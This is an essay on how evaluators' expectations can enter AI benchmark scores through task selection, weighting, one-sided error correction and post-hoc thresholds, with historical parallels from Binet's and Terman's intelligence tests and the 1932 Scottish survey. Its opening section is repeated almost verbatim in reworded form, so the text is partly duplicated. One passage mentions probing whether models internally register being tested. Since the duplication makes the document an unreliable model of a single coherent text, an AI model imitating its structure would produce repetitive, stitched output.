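# How the choice and weighting of tasks in AI capability evaluations can build in the expected answer

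## What goes into an evaluation score and how an expectation can enter it

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The evaluator gives the model questions or tasks, marks the answers and reports a figure, such as the share of problems solved or a rank among other models. A benchmark is an evaluation whose tasks and marking method are published in a fixed form that anyone can run. Companies cite benchmark scores when they release models, and regulators use them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

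An evaluation score measures how a model did on certain tasks, marked under certain rules. People read it as a measure of something broader, such as skill at programming or how dangerous the model would be if someone misused it. Somebody chose the tasks and the rules, and that person usually already had an opinion about how well the model would do. That opinion can affect the score through those choices, even if nobody cheats.

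### The parts of a score

An evaluation starts from a construct, the ability that a test should measure and that nobody can observe directly. "Mathematical reasoning" is a construct. To get at it the evaluator needs items, the single questions or tasks that each receive a mark, and takes them from an item pool, which is all the candidates on hand. A selection rule determines which candidates enter the final test, and a scoring rule turns each answer into a mark. Weights settle how much each mark counts towards the total. (A plain average is a choice of weights too: every item counts the same.)

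GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, is a simple example. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe its construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning, its items as short-answer word problems, and its scoring rule as an exact match with the right answer.

Evaluators often interpret a total score by comparing it with a human baseline, which is the performance or completion time of people on the same tasks. Psychologists do something similar when they norm a test, interpreting a raw score by its place among the scores of a chosen group, the norm sample. The choice of people matters a great deal, because a score of 60% looks weak if they scored 95% and strong if they scored 30%. An evaluation may also have a threshold, or cut score, at which a decision changes. For example, a company might add safeguards or a regulator might intervene if the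 score is above it.

Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a total score as a measure of the construct it is named after. The term came from a committee of the American Psychological Association in the early 1950s, and the classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). For many traits, they had no outside standard to check a test against. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and the correlation alone cannot settle which. But each reading also predicts other correlations, which the tester can check. If scores also track fraternity brothers' ratings of "tenseness" but have almost nothing to do with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the more plausible reading. Cronbach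 and Meehl therefore attach validity to an interpretation of the scores, writing that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Item-total correlation measures how strongly success on one item goes with a high score on the whole test. If strong models tend to fail an item that weak models pass, the correlation is negative, and the item may be flawed, perhaps because its answer key is wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that negative values should not occur when all items reflect one ability in a certain simple way, so a negative value is a useful sign of a faulty item.

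The "simple way" comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its simplest member, the Rasch model, can be written as

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

where p is the probability of a correct answer, θ the ability of the test-taker and b the difficulty of the item. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is 50%; one unit more ability raises it to 73%. Fuller versions add a discrimination parameter for how sharply an item separates strong from weak test-takers. The method can save a lot of testing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), researchers fitted such models to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and the answers of 192 AI models, and three fixed tests of 25 items each were enough to recover the three underlying traits.

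Neither tool shows what the items measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that a good statistical fit doesn't settle this, and Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency can even lower validity. If an evaluator drops every item that correlates poorly with the total, the remaining items correlate more strongly with one another, and whatever most of the pool happened to measure becomes the construct.

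### One pool, two scores

For example, an evaluator might have a pool of 100 programming tasks but be able to mark only 20, because marking is expensive. Half of the tasks are short, and half would take a skilled programmer a day. The model can solve 35 of the 50 short tasks and 15 of the 50 long ones, or 50 in total.

One evaluator reasons that real programming work is long and draws 20 tasks at random from the long half of the pool, with an expected result of 6 solved, or 30%. A colleague wants only tasks whose answers a program can check without dispute, which in this pool are the short ones, and the expected result is 14 solved out of 20, or 70%. Both rules are defensible, and neither evaluator looked at the model's answers when choosing tasks. Both scores are accurate for the tasks they cover.

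Luck could do this occasionally. A random draw of 20 from the whole pool comes out at 30% or lower, or at 70% or higher, about 8% of the time. The two rules do it as a matter of course, and error bars give no warning, since the error bar around 30% describes uncertainty about long tasks only. If w is the share of long tasks in the final test, the expected score is

0.30w + 0.70(1 − w)

so the evaluator can have any figure from 30% to 70% by setting w. Selection is weighting with some of the weights at zero.

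The selection rule can also change rankings. A rival model that solves 25 of the long tasks and 25 of the short ones scores 50% under either rule, so the first model trails it by 20 points in one test and leads it by 20 in the other. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially alter the ranking of methods. The rival's score stays the same because a selection rule changes a model's score only when it selects for a property that correlates with that model's success. Many disputes about task choice would be resolved if the parties first checked for such a correlation.

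### Three routes for an expectation

So far, neither evaluator needed to expect a particular result. But suppose the one who chose long tasks already thought the model was overrated, and found the argument for long tasks persuasive partly for that reason. The expectation has then entered through the design of the test. It can also enter when evaluators correct errors, or when they choose a threshold or an interpretation after seeing the score.

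In extreme cases, the design of a test or experiment determines its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), drawing on the historian Peter Galison, describes one of the experiments that eventually searched for "weak neutral currents", a type of particle interaction. The apparatus originally recorded an event only if it produced a particle called a muon. Neutral currents do not produce muons, so it would have found none however many occurred. The team changed the apparatus only after others had stressed the theoretical importance of the search. Similarly, if a test contains only items that today's models fail, their result is fixed in advance. The makers of the Stanford-Binet intelligence test faced related choices long before.

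More often, the design makes a result more likely without guaranteeing it. Some researchers try to measure whether a model internally registers that it is being tested by comparing its internal activity on prompts that announce an evaluation with its activity on ordinary prompts. They then ask whether larger models score higher. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows that, in every model family measured, the correlation between score and model size was positive or negative depending on the wording of the prompts, so a researcher could get either result by choosing the wording.

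An expectation can also enter a score less visibly, through the way evaluators correct errors. Every scoring process produces errors, and people look for errors when a result surprises them. Suppose that, in the pool of 100, the scorer wrongly passes 5 answers and wrongly fails 5 others, so that the recorded total is still 50. An evaluator who expects a weak model rechecks only the passes, removes the 5 false ones and reports 45. One who expects a strong model rechecks only the failures and reports 55. This one-sided checking is hard to spot from outside because each correction is right.

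When Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which links its magnetism to its rotation, they stopped looking for systematic errors once their value came out at 1, as their theory predicted. Later repetitions settled on a value that disagreed with the theory. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar case in AI. The researchers had asked models to put the answer on a line of its own, but their scoring program read the whole response and took the last option mentioned. If a model answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program scored the last option in the explanation. On one test, this gave the researchers' fine-tuned model a spurious lead of 29.8 percentage points. It was one of four faults that each produced a plausible result, which the researchers believed, wrote up and later withdrew. They deserve credit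 for publishing the list, since many such faults presumably go undetected because the results don't look odd.

The last way an expectation can enter is after scoring, through the choice of pass mark and the interpretation of the score. A score of 50% passes if the mark is 40% and fails if it is 60%, so an evaluator who sets the mark after seeing the score can choose the result. The evaluator can also choose how strong a conclusion to draw. Salaudeen and colleagues consider a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person might conclude that the system can handle textbook linear algebra, and another that it reasons about mathematics at the level of a human expert. The second claim needs far more support than the score provides. An unwelcome score can also be explained away. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction: the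 test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was badly run. A researcher can usually find one that spares the favoured belief. Cronbach and Meehl allow all three, but they require anyone who revises the test or the theory to collect fresh data before publishing the new interpretation.

Researchers can move a threshold for good reasons that don't depend on which result they hope for. In the 1960s, particle physicists raised their informal threshold for announcing a new particle from three standard deviations to four, because they were plotting so many graphs each year that chance alone would probably produce a three-deviation bump in one of them.

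These routes differ from fraud, which requires intent, and from two other better-known faults. One is training on the test items, which makes a model's score misleading even if the evaluator has no opinion about the result. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a coding benchmark with items copied from a tutorial website, on which the top models are the ones that trained on that site. Their scores are stable but reflect memorization. The other fault is weak prompting, where poor instructions or missing tools keep a model from showing what it can do. This is a fault in how the test is run, though the line is blurry because an evaluator who expects failure may give up early on finding better prompts.

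## What goes into an evaluation score and how an expectation can enter it

An AI capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The evaluator sets the model questions or tasks, marks the answers and reports a figure, such as the share of problems solved or a rank among other models. A benchmark is an evaluation whose tasks and marking method are published in a fixed form that anyone can run. Companies cite benchmark scores when they release models, and regulators also rely on them. Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues note in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025).

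An evaluation score measures how well a model did on particular tasks, marked under particular rules. People read it as a measure of something broader, such as programming skill or the danger the model poses in the wrong hands. Whoever chose the tasks and rules usually had an opinion beforehand about how well the model would do, and that opinion can influence the score even if nobody cheats.

### The parts of a score

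An evaluation starts from a construct, the ability that a test should measure and that nobody can observe directly. "Mathematical reasoning" is a construct. To get at it the evaluator needs items, the single questions or tasks that each receive a mark, and takes them from an item pool, which is all the candidates on hand. A selection rule determines which candidates enter the final test, and a scoring rule turns each answer into a mark. Weights settle how much each mark counts towards the total. (A plain average is a choice of weights too: every item counts the same.)

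GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, is a simple example. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) identifies its construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning, its items as short-answer word problems, and its scoring rule as an exact match with the right answer.

Evaluators often interpret a total score by comparing it with a human baseline, which is the performance or completion time of people on the same tasks. Psychologists do something similar when they norm a test, interpreting a raw score by its place among the scores of a chosen group, the norm sample. The choice of people matters a great deal, because a score of 60% looks weak if they scored 95% and impressive if they scored 30%. Finally, there may be a threshold, or cut score, at which a decision changes. Above it, for example, a company adds safeguards or a regulator steps in.

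Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the total score as a measure of the construct it is named for. The term came from a committee of the American Psychological Association in the early 1950s, and the classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). It addresses the many traits for which no outside standard exists to check a test against. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and the correlation alone does not show which. But each reading also predicts other things, which the tester can check. If scores also track fraternity brothers' ratings of "tenseness" but have almost no relation to social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the more likely reading.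 Cronbach and Meehl thus treat validity as a property of an interpretation, writing that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Item-total correlation measures how strongly success on one item goes with a high score on the whole test. If strong models tend to fail an item that weak models pass, the correlation is negative, and the item may be faulty, perhaps because its answer key is wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that negative values should not occur when all items reflect one ability in a certain simple way, so a negative value is a useful warning sign.

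The "simple way" comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its simplest member, the Rasch model, has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

where p is the probability of a correct answer, θ the ability of the test-taker and b the difficulty of the item. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is 50%; one unit more ability raises it to 73%. Fuller versions add a discrimination parameter for how sharply an item separates strong from weak test-takers. The method can save a lot of testing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), researchers fitted such models to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and the answers of 192 AI models, and three fixed tests of 25 items each were enough to recover the three underlying traits.

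Neither tool shows what the items measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that a good statistical fit doesn't settle this, and Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency can even lower validity. If an evaluator drops every item that correlates poorly with the total, the remaining items agree with one another better than before, but the construct becomes whatever most of the original pool happened to measure.

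### One pool, two scores

Suppose an evaluator has a pool of 100 programming tasks but can afford to mark only 20. Half of the tasks are long ones that would take a skilled programmer a day, and half are short. The model being tested solves 50 of the 100 tasks, 15 of them long and 35 short.

One evaluator reasons that real programming work is long, draws 20 tasks at random from the long half of the pool, and can expect the model to solve 6 of them, or 30%. A colleague wants only tasks whose answers a program can check without dispute, which in this pool happen to be the short ones, and can expect the model to solve 14 of 20, or 70%. Both rules are defensible, neither evaluator looked at the model's answers, and each figure is accurate for the kind of task sampled.

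Luck could do this occasionally. A random draw of 20 from the whole pool comes out at 30% or lower, or at 70% or higher, about 8% of the time. The two rules do it as a matter of course, and error bars give no warning, since the error bar around 30% describes uncertainty about long tasks only. If w is the share of long tasks in the final test, the expected score is

0.30w + 0.70(1 − w)

so the evaluator can have any figure from 30% to 70% by setting w. Selection is weighting with some of the weights at zero.

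The selection rule can also change how models rank. A rival model that solves 25 of the long tasks and 25 of the short ones scores 50% under either rule, so the first model trails it by 20 points in one test and leads it by 20 in the other. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis, which holds that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially alter the ranking of methods in this way. The rival's score stays the same because it does equally well on long and short tasks. A selection rule affects a model's score only if it selects for a property that correlates with that model's success, and checking for this first would resolve many disputes about task choice.

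### Three routes for an expectation

So far, neither evaluator needed to expect a particular result. But if the one who chose long tasks already thought the model was overrated, and found the argument for long tasks persuasive partly for that reason, then that expectation influenced the design of the test. An expectation can also influence how evaluators correct errors, or which threshold or interpretation they choose after seeing the score.

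In the extreme case, a test's design determines its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives an example from particle physics, taken from the historian Peter Galison. One of the experiments that searched for "weak neutral currents", a type of particle interaction, was originally designed to record an event only if it produced a particle called a muon. Neutral currents do not produce muons, so the apparatus would have found none however many occurred. The team changed the design only after others had stressed the theoretical importance of the search. A test made up solely of items that today's models fail also determines those models' result in advance. The makers of the Stanford-Binet intelligence test faced related choices long before these models existed.

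More often, the design influences the result without determining it. For example, some researchers try to measure whether a model internally registers that it is being tested. They compare its internal activity on prompts that announce an evaluation with its activity on ordinary prompts, then ask whether larger models score higher. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that, in every model family measured, the correlation between score and model size was positive or negative depending on the wording of the prompts, so a researcher could get either result by choosing the wording.

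An expectation can also enter a score through the way errors are corrected. Every scoring process makes mistakes, and people look for them when a result surprises them. If the scorer wrongly passes 5 answers in the earlier pool of 100 and wrongly fails 5 others, the recorded total is still 50. An evaluator who expects a weak model rechecks only the passes, removes the 5 false ones and reports 45, while one who expects a strong model rechecks only the failures and reports 55. Outsiders have trouble spotting this one-sided checking because each correction is right.

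Einstein and the physicist de Haas stopped looking for systematic errors in their measurement of the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation, once they got the value of 1 that their theory predicted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on experiment, later repetitions settled on a value that disagreed with the theory. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a recent case in AI. The researchers had asked models to put the answer on its own line, but their scoring program read the whole response and took the last option mentioned. A model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong was therefore scored on the last option in its explanation. On one test, this gave the fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 percentage points. The paper lists this among four faults that each produced a plausible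 result, which the researchers believed, wrote up and later withdrew. Many such faults presumably go undetected because nothing about the result looks odd.

Finally, an expectation can enter after scoring, when evaluators interpret the result. A score of 50% is a pass if the pass mark is 40% and a failure if it is 60%, so an evaluator who sets the mark after seeing the score can choose the outcome. Evaluators can also choose how much to conclude from a score. Salaudeen and colleagues consider a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. From that 75%, one person might conclude that the system can handle textbook linear algebra, and another that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which needs far more support than the score provides. An unwelcome score can also be explained in several ways. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for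 a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment did not test it properly. A researcher can usually find one that preserves the favoured belief. Cronbach and Meehl allow all three, provided that anyone who revises the test or the theory collects fresh data before publishing the new interpretation.

Researchers can have good reasons to move a threshold that don't depend on the result they hope for. Particle physicists once raised their informal threshold for announcing a new particle from three standard deviations to four, because they were plotting so many graphs each year that chance alone would probably produce a three-deviation bump somewhere.

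Some better-known faults differ from the three routes, which require only that evaluators have ordinary confidence in their own opinions. If a model has trained on the test items, its score will be misleading even if the evaluator has no opinion about what it can do. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a coding benchmark with items copied from a tutorial website. The top models on it are the ones that trained on that site, so their scores reflect memorization even though they are perfectly stable. Weak prompting, where poor instructions or missing tools keep a model from showing what it can do, is a fault in running the test, although the distinction is less clear when someone who expects failure gives up early on better prompts. Fraud differs from the three routes because it requires intent.

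### The experimenter's regress

The natural safeguard is to check that the test works, which people tend to do by seeing whether it gives sensible answers. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, called the circularity in this the experimenter's regress. People need a good instrument to get the correct result, but they need to know the correct result to tell whether the instrument is good. When the correct result is in dispute, people judge a new instrument sound if it gives the answer they already believe.

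Collins's main case was the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed to detect about seven a day with a large aluminium bar, far more than cosmological theory allowed. Six other experiments found nothing. Feiten recounts in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Weber faulted all six, and his critics faulted five. Physicists whom Collins interviewed resorted to criteria such as the size of a laboratory or the experimenter's personality.

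The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin disagrees, for reasons given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on experiment. Weber's critics exchanged data and programs, and they still saw nothing when they ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, which Weber's method failed to do. Collins replies that such calibration assumes that an artificial pulse resembles a real wave, and one physicist at the time contested that assumption. Still, Franklin's argument about Weber seems stronger, because the critics had checks that did not depend on whether the waves existed. Collins's later position is also milder than the label suggests. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018) claims only that data do not settle a dispute in the short term while some scientists are ready to argue.

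Makers of AI benchmarks face the same temptation. They run some familiar models on a new benchmark, conclude that it works if the famous ones score highest, and look for a bug if a famous one comes last. A better check, similar to the injected pulse, is to run a reference solution known to be correct through the scoring program. If the solution fails, the scorer is broken, regardless of what anyone thinks of the models. Collins's worry also applies here, because a scorer that handles reference solutions properly may still be marking the wrong kind of task.

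### When prior theory is legitimate

An evaluator has to start with some theory. Choosing items for a reasoning test requires a view of what reasoning is, just as interpreting a thermometer reading requires assumptions about heat. These assumptions don't have to make the test circular, even when they overlap with the claim being tested. For example, a mercury thermometer relies on mercury expanding when heated, which is a problem if the experiment is meant to test whether things expand when heated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement explains that an experimenter can first calibrate the thermometer against one that works on another principle, such as one that holds a gas at constant volume.

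An initial belief can also help establish a measure that people later trust more than the belief itself. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments, but later they trusted the scale over the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl call this lifting oneself by one's bootstraps and consider it legitimate because the new measure also agreed with further observations. Intelligence testers chose items partly because older children did better on them, but Cronbach and Meehl were wary of too close a fit and would suspect an item that correlated 0.95 with age in an elementary school.

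The evaluator's theory of the ability being tested has to shape the items, but a forecast of the scores should not. The evaluator should state the theory openly enough for others to reject it. Theory and forecast sometimes overlap, as when a test maker validates a test by confirming that larger models do better on it. That check is fair if there is independent reason to think larger models are more able, but the maker cannot then cite the same test as evidence that they are.

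### How often evaluators justify their choices

Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark makers handle constructs, tasks, scoring and claims in 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445 and coded each one on those four aspects.

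Of the articles, 53.4% offered evidence for construct validity, and the reviewers counted fairly light evidence, such as a suggestion that the design better captured what users want. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Readily available datasets supplied all the items for 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items for another 27.0%, while 17.1% used random sampling from a defined set of tasks at least in part. Only 32.4% included a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

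Questions reused for convenience can reflect choices their writers made for another purpose. AIME is a school mathematics contest without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from AIME questions therefore provides little evidence of how well models handle awkward numbers.

The review leaves out most of what AI companies produce for themselves, and two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When a justification is missing, readers have no way to tell whether anyone's expectation shaped the test.

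In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias", often ranked the models quite differently, so the choice of benchmark can change which model looks safer. Rankings from capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as rankings from those with the same label. Swapping a "reasoning" test for a "knowledge" test may therefore change little about which model ranks higher, but it also suggests that the labels don't reliably separate different abilities. Comparing rankings also can't show whether a model's score should have been 30% or 70%.

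## How intelligence testers chose items and norms to fit what they expected

The makers of the first intelligence tests had no outside standard for how many questions an average child should get right. They therefore arranged the questions to give average children average scores. They said so openly, and it was a sensible way to build a scale, but people have often mistaken the results of that arrangement for discoveries about children.

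### Placing items by age

The psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon published their first intelligence scale in Paris in 1905. It listed 30 short tasks in rough order of difficulty. In 1908 they sorted 56 tasks by age, from 3 to 13, and introduced the idea of "mental age". The 1911 revision had five tasks for almost every age.

Binet tried his tasks on about 200 children. If older children passed a task hardly more often than younger ones, he dropped it. He kept it if the pass rate rose steeply with age and if children he already knew to be bright passed more often than dull children of the same age. He then assigned each remaining task to the age at which about two-thirds to three-quarters of children passed it. A task that 10% of five-year-olds and 70% of seven-year-olds could do became a seven-year task. A nine-year-old who did only as well on the tasks as normal eight-year-olds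 had a mental age of eight.

Brigham (1917) pointed out in *Variable Factors in the Binet Tests* that this procedure rests on three assumptions: that success on the tasks rises with age, that it rises with intelligence, and that intelligence rises with age. Any one of them could be true without the others. A scale built the same way from height, weight and grip strength would give every child an "age" that mostly reflected physical growth. A scale made of spelling and geography questions would mostly reflect schooling. The age rule removes some bad items, but it can't show that the remaining ones measure intelligence.

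### Moving items until the average was 100

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, found that Binet had put many tasks at the wrong age. The average five-year-old had a mental age of nearly six on the scale, and the average twelve-year-old had one of about eleven. These errors mattered more once testers began using the intelligence quotient, or IQ, which is mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. *The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale*, by Terman, Lyman and colleagues, reports that on the 1908 scale an IQ of 110 at age six meant no more than 100 at nine or 90 at twelve. An average child's IQ would therefore have seemed to fall every year.

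Terman and his colleagues tested about 1,000 children, 905 of them aged 5 to 14, and wrote down the answers word for word so that they could rescore them later. Wherever the median mental age came out too high or too low, Terman moved tasks to a different age level or changed the standard for a pass. He did this three times, rescoring all the records each time, until the median IQ was close to 100 at every age from 4 to 14. Of Binet's 54 tasks, he left 19 in place, moved 32 and dropped 3.

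Suppose the median eight-year-old passes every task up to year eight and three of the six tasks for year nine, each worth two months. That child has a mental age of eight and a half and an IQ of 106. If the tester replaces those three tasks with harder ones that the child fails, the IQ falls to 100, although the child's ability has not changed.

The average of 100 is therefore a convention, not a measure of how able children are. If testers reset it each time, it also can't show that one generation is brighter than the last. Other features of the scores, such as whether children keep their rank, can be findings. Terman and colleagues retested 18 children after two to four years and corrected the first scores for the new placing of the tasks. They found that no IQ had moved by more than 8 points and that the median change was 4.

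How a scale's tasks were spread across difficulty levels could also change a person's diagnosis. Terman picked out 104 adults whose mental age on his scale was between 12 and 14, just above the range testers then called "feeble-minded". Half of them tested below 12 on a rival American version of Binet's scale. Terman's version had more hard tasks, so these adults had more chances to earn credit.

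Terman also checked each task against the whole scale. He divided the children of each age into those with an IQ below 90, from 90 to 109, and of 110 or more, and kept a task only if the top group passed it decidedly more often than the bottom group. This was an early form of selection by item-total correlation. He concluded that anyone who accepted the scale had to accept every task that met this standard. That conclusion is too strong, because naming coins, for example, might correlate with a high total score only because both reflect what children pick up at home.

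Teachers' estimates of the children's intelligence were a more independent check. They correlated 0.48 with IQ, and in some comparisons teacher and test disagreed by two steps on a five-step scale in about one case out of ten. Terman studied those cases and blamed nearly all of them on the teachers, saying they had overlooked that a child was old or young for the grade. He was probably right about many. But he investigated only the disagreements, so his check could hardly have shown that his scale was wrong.

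### Whose average it was

Testers who fix the average at 100 still have to choose whose average it is. Terman picked schools in communities of average social status and tested every child who was within two months of a birthday, regardless of grade. He then left foreign-born children out of the results. For the adult levels he relied on 30 businessmen, 150 unemployed migrants, 150 delinquents and a few dozen high-school students. This group was not a cross-section of American adults, but it set the level that the scale called "average adult".

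The scale quickly spread far beyond such groups. Time magazine reported in 1937 that some 250,000 schoolchildren, inmates of institutions for young offenders and others had taken it the year before. In 1937 Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill also brought out a second revision, described in their book *Measuring Intelligence*. It came in two equivalent forms, which the Science Museum Group says guarded against coaching. The new norm sample was much larger, at 3,184 people aged one and a half to 18, but all were white and born in the United States. Until the norms of 1972, the test compared Black children with a group from which the testers had excluded them.

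Leaving a group out of the norms has a fairly small effect on the size of its score gap. Suppose the excluded group makes up 10% of the population and averages 15 points below the rest, with a standard deviation of 15 within each group. Including it lowers the overall average by 1.5 points, so everybody's IQ rises by about that much. It also widens the spread slightly, which shrinks the gap from 15 points to about 14.4. The exclusion probably matters more at an earlier stage, because the answers of the children in the sample also determine which items are kept and how hard they appear to be.

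The Scottish Council for Research in Education avoided the problem of choosing a sample by testing nearly every child in Scotland born in 1921. Teachers gave a group test to 87,498 of them in June 1932, and *The Intelligence of Scottish Children* (1933) reported the results. The Council had considered testing only a third of the children, but could see no way to make the selection representative.

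Even when a complete age group is tested, its scores can be explained in more than one way. Children in Halifax, an English town, took the same verbal test a few months earlier and had a median of 42.4 marks out of 76, against about 38 for Scottish children of the same age. The Halifax pupils were used to such tests, and this one helped decide who got a free place at a secondary school, while in Scotland nothing depended on the result. The Scottish investigators admitted that they were "naturally inclined to hope" that this explained the difference. The secretary of the Halifax education committee attributed it to his schools instead.

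The investigators then found a way to check. Forty-nine of the Halifax children had also taken an individual Binet test, on which no school place depended. Scottish children of the same mental age scored 3.5 marks lower on the group test, so the Halifax advantage was larger than the children's Binet results could explain. The Council concluded that motivation and practice could add as much as 3 points of IQ. Forty-nine children is a small number, but the comparison could have gone against the Scots, which is more than can be said for Terman's review of the teachers. (Anyone who pays people to set a human baseline for an AI model has to ask how hard they tried, too.)

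### Were equal scores for boys and girls manufactured?

It is partly true that boys and girls get equal IQ scores only because test makers threw out the items on which they scored differently, but this popular account has the order of events wrong.

When Terman chose the items for the 1916 scale, he looked at whether success on each one rose with age and agreed with the rest of the scale. He had no rule about sex, and he compared the 457 boys and 448 girls aged 5 to 14 only after choosing the items. The girls had a small lead at most ages up to 13, which Terman and colleagues put at 2 to 4% of IQ on average. At age 11, their median was 101 and the boys' was 96. At 14 the boys led by 100 to 96, which Terman attributed to the number of 14-year-old girls who had already moved up to high school, where his team had not tested.

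Terman thought that the girls' lead was probably real and too small to matter. He also found no sign that boys' scores varied more, although many people at the time used that idea to explain why so few women were eminent. His results did not simply match what his contemporaries expected, and the near-equality came from a scale that nobody had balanced for sex.

How boys and girls compared overall depended on the mix of tasks. Boys were decidedly better at arithmetical reasoning, making change, and working out the time on a clock with its hands reversed. Girls were better at repeating digits, finding rhymes, drawing designs from memory, and tying a bow. Terman kept tasks of both kinds, and the differences largely cancelled out. A scale with twice as much arithmetic and no rhymes would have favoured boys, and he could have defended it on the same grounds.

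For the 1937 revision of the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, Terman and Merrill dropped a few of the trial tasks that showed the largest sex differences, because they considered them probably unfair. They kept many others on which boys and girls differed, since these differences roughly balanced out. In 1942, the Stanford psychologist Quinn McNemar published a detailed statistical analysis of the revision's data, including sex differences. But no analysis of the total scores could provide independent evidence that the sexes were equal, because part of the equality came from how the tasks were selected.

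The Scottish survey contains a clear example of the rule. Its investigators wanted some picture tests for children who would score very low on the verbal part, and at Halifax they tried one in which children counted the cubes in drawings of piled-up blocks. They rejected it because boys did much better than girls and because too many children scored zero, including some intelligent ones, apparently because the instructions were too short. But they thought better instructions might have fixed the second problem, as they had for another picture test that the investigators kept, so the sex difference was probably decisive. The replacement, in which children matched digits to pictures, worked so badly in Scotland that the Council stopped tabulating the results.

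The investigators were less strict about individual questions in the verbal test, as their counts for 500 boys and 500 girls show. One question asked how metals can be joined, and 43% of the boys but 26% of the girls chose riveting. Another described a boy's relatives and asked how many aunts he had, which 46% of the girls and 35% of the boys got right. A test made entirely of questions like the first would have put boys ahead, and one made entirely of questions like the second would have put girls ahead. With the actual mix, the national averages were 34.5 marks for boys and 34.4 for girls.

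Boys and girls had equal averages, but a larger share of boys scored at both extremes: 4.3% of boys and 3.3% of girls scored 60 marks or more, and 8.1% of boys and 6.4% of girls scored below 10. This result contradicts Terman's finding on variability and is based on far more children.

In the same survey, a thousand children also took an individual test based on Terman's 1916 scale. Boys had a mean IQ of 103.0 and girls 100.2, whereas girls had been ahead in California. Sampling probably accounts for part of the Scottish gap, because the boys selected were further above their national average on the group test than the girls were. The two studies suggest that sex differences on the 1916 items were a few points at most, and that even their direction could change with the children tested. The makers of later tests therefore reduced a difference that was already small.

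### The asymmetry argument

Critics of intelligence testing use this history to argue that a tester's choice of which gaps to remove reveals what the tester already believed. The critics point out that when boys and girls score differently on an item, the tester calls the item unfair and removes it, but when rich and poor children or Black and white children score differently, the tester keeps the item and reports the gap as a fact about the children. The tester could have used the same procedure in both cases.

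The argument fits 1937 better than 1916. In the earlier work, Terman treated both the sex gap and the class gap as real. Teachers sorted about half the children by social class, and the median IQ was 93 in the "inferior" group and 107 in the "superior" group. Terman rejected other psychologists' proposals to judge children against their own sex or their own class. He treated the class gap differently by attributing it to inborn endowment, and here his expectation seems to have gone beyond his evidence.

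Terman's main statistical argument for heredity was that the correlation between IQ and social class fell from 0.43 among the younger children to 0.29 among the older ones. He reasoned that if homes caused the IQ gap between classes, the correlation should have grown the longer children lived in them. But environment could explain the fall at least as easily as heredity, because the older children had spent years in the same schools, learning things that only some of them had learned at home. Terman's other evidence included teachers' ratings of intelligence and school work, which a child's background could also affect.

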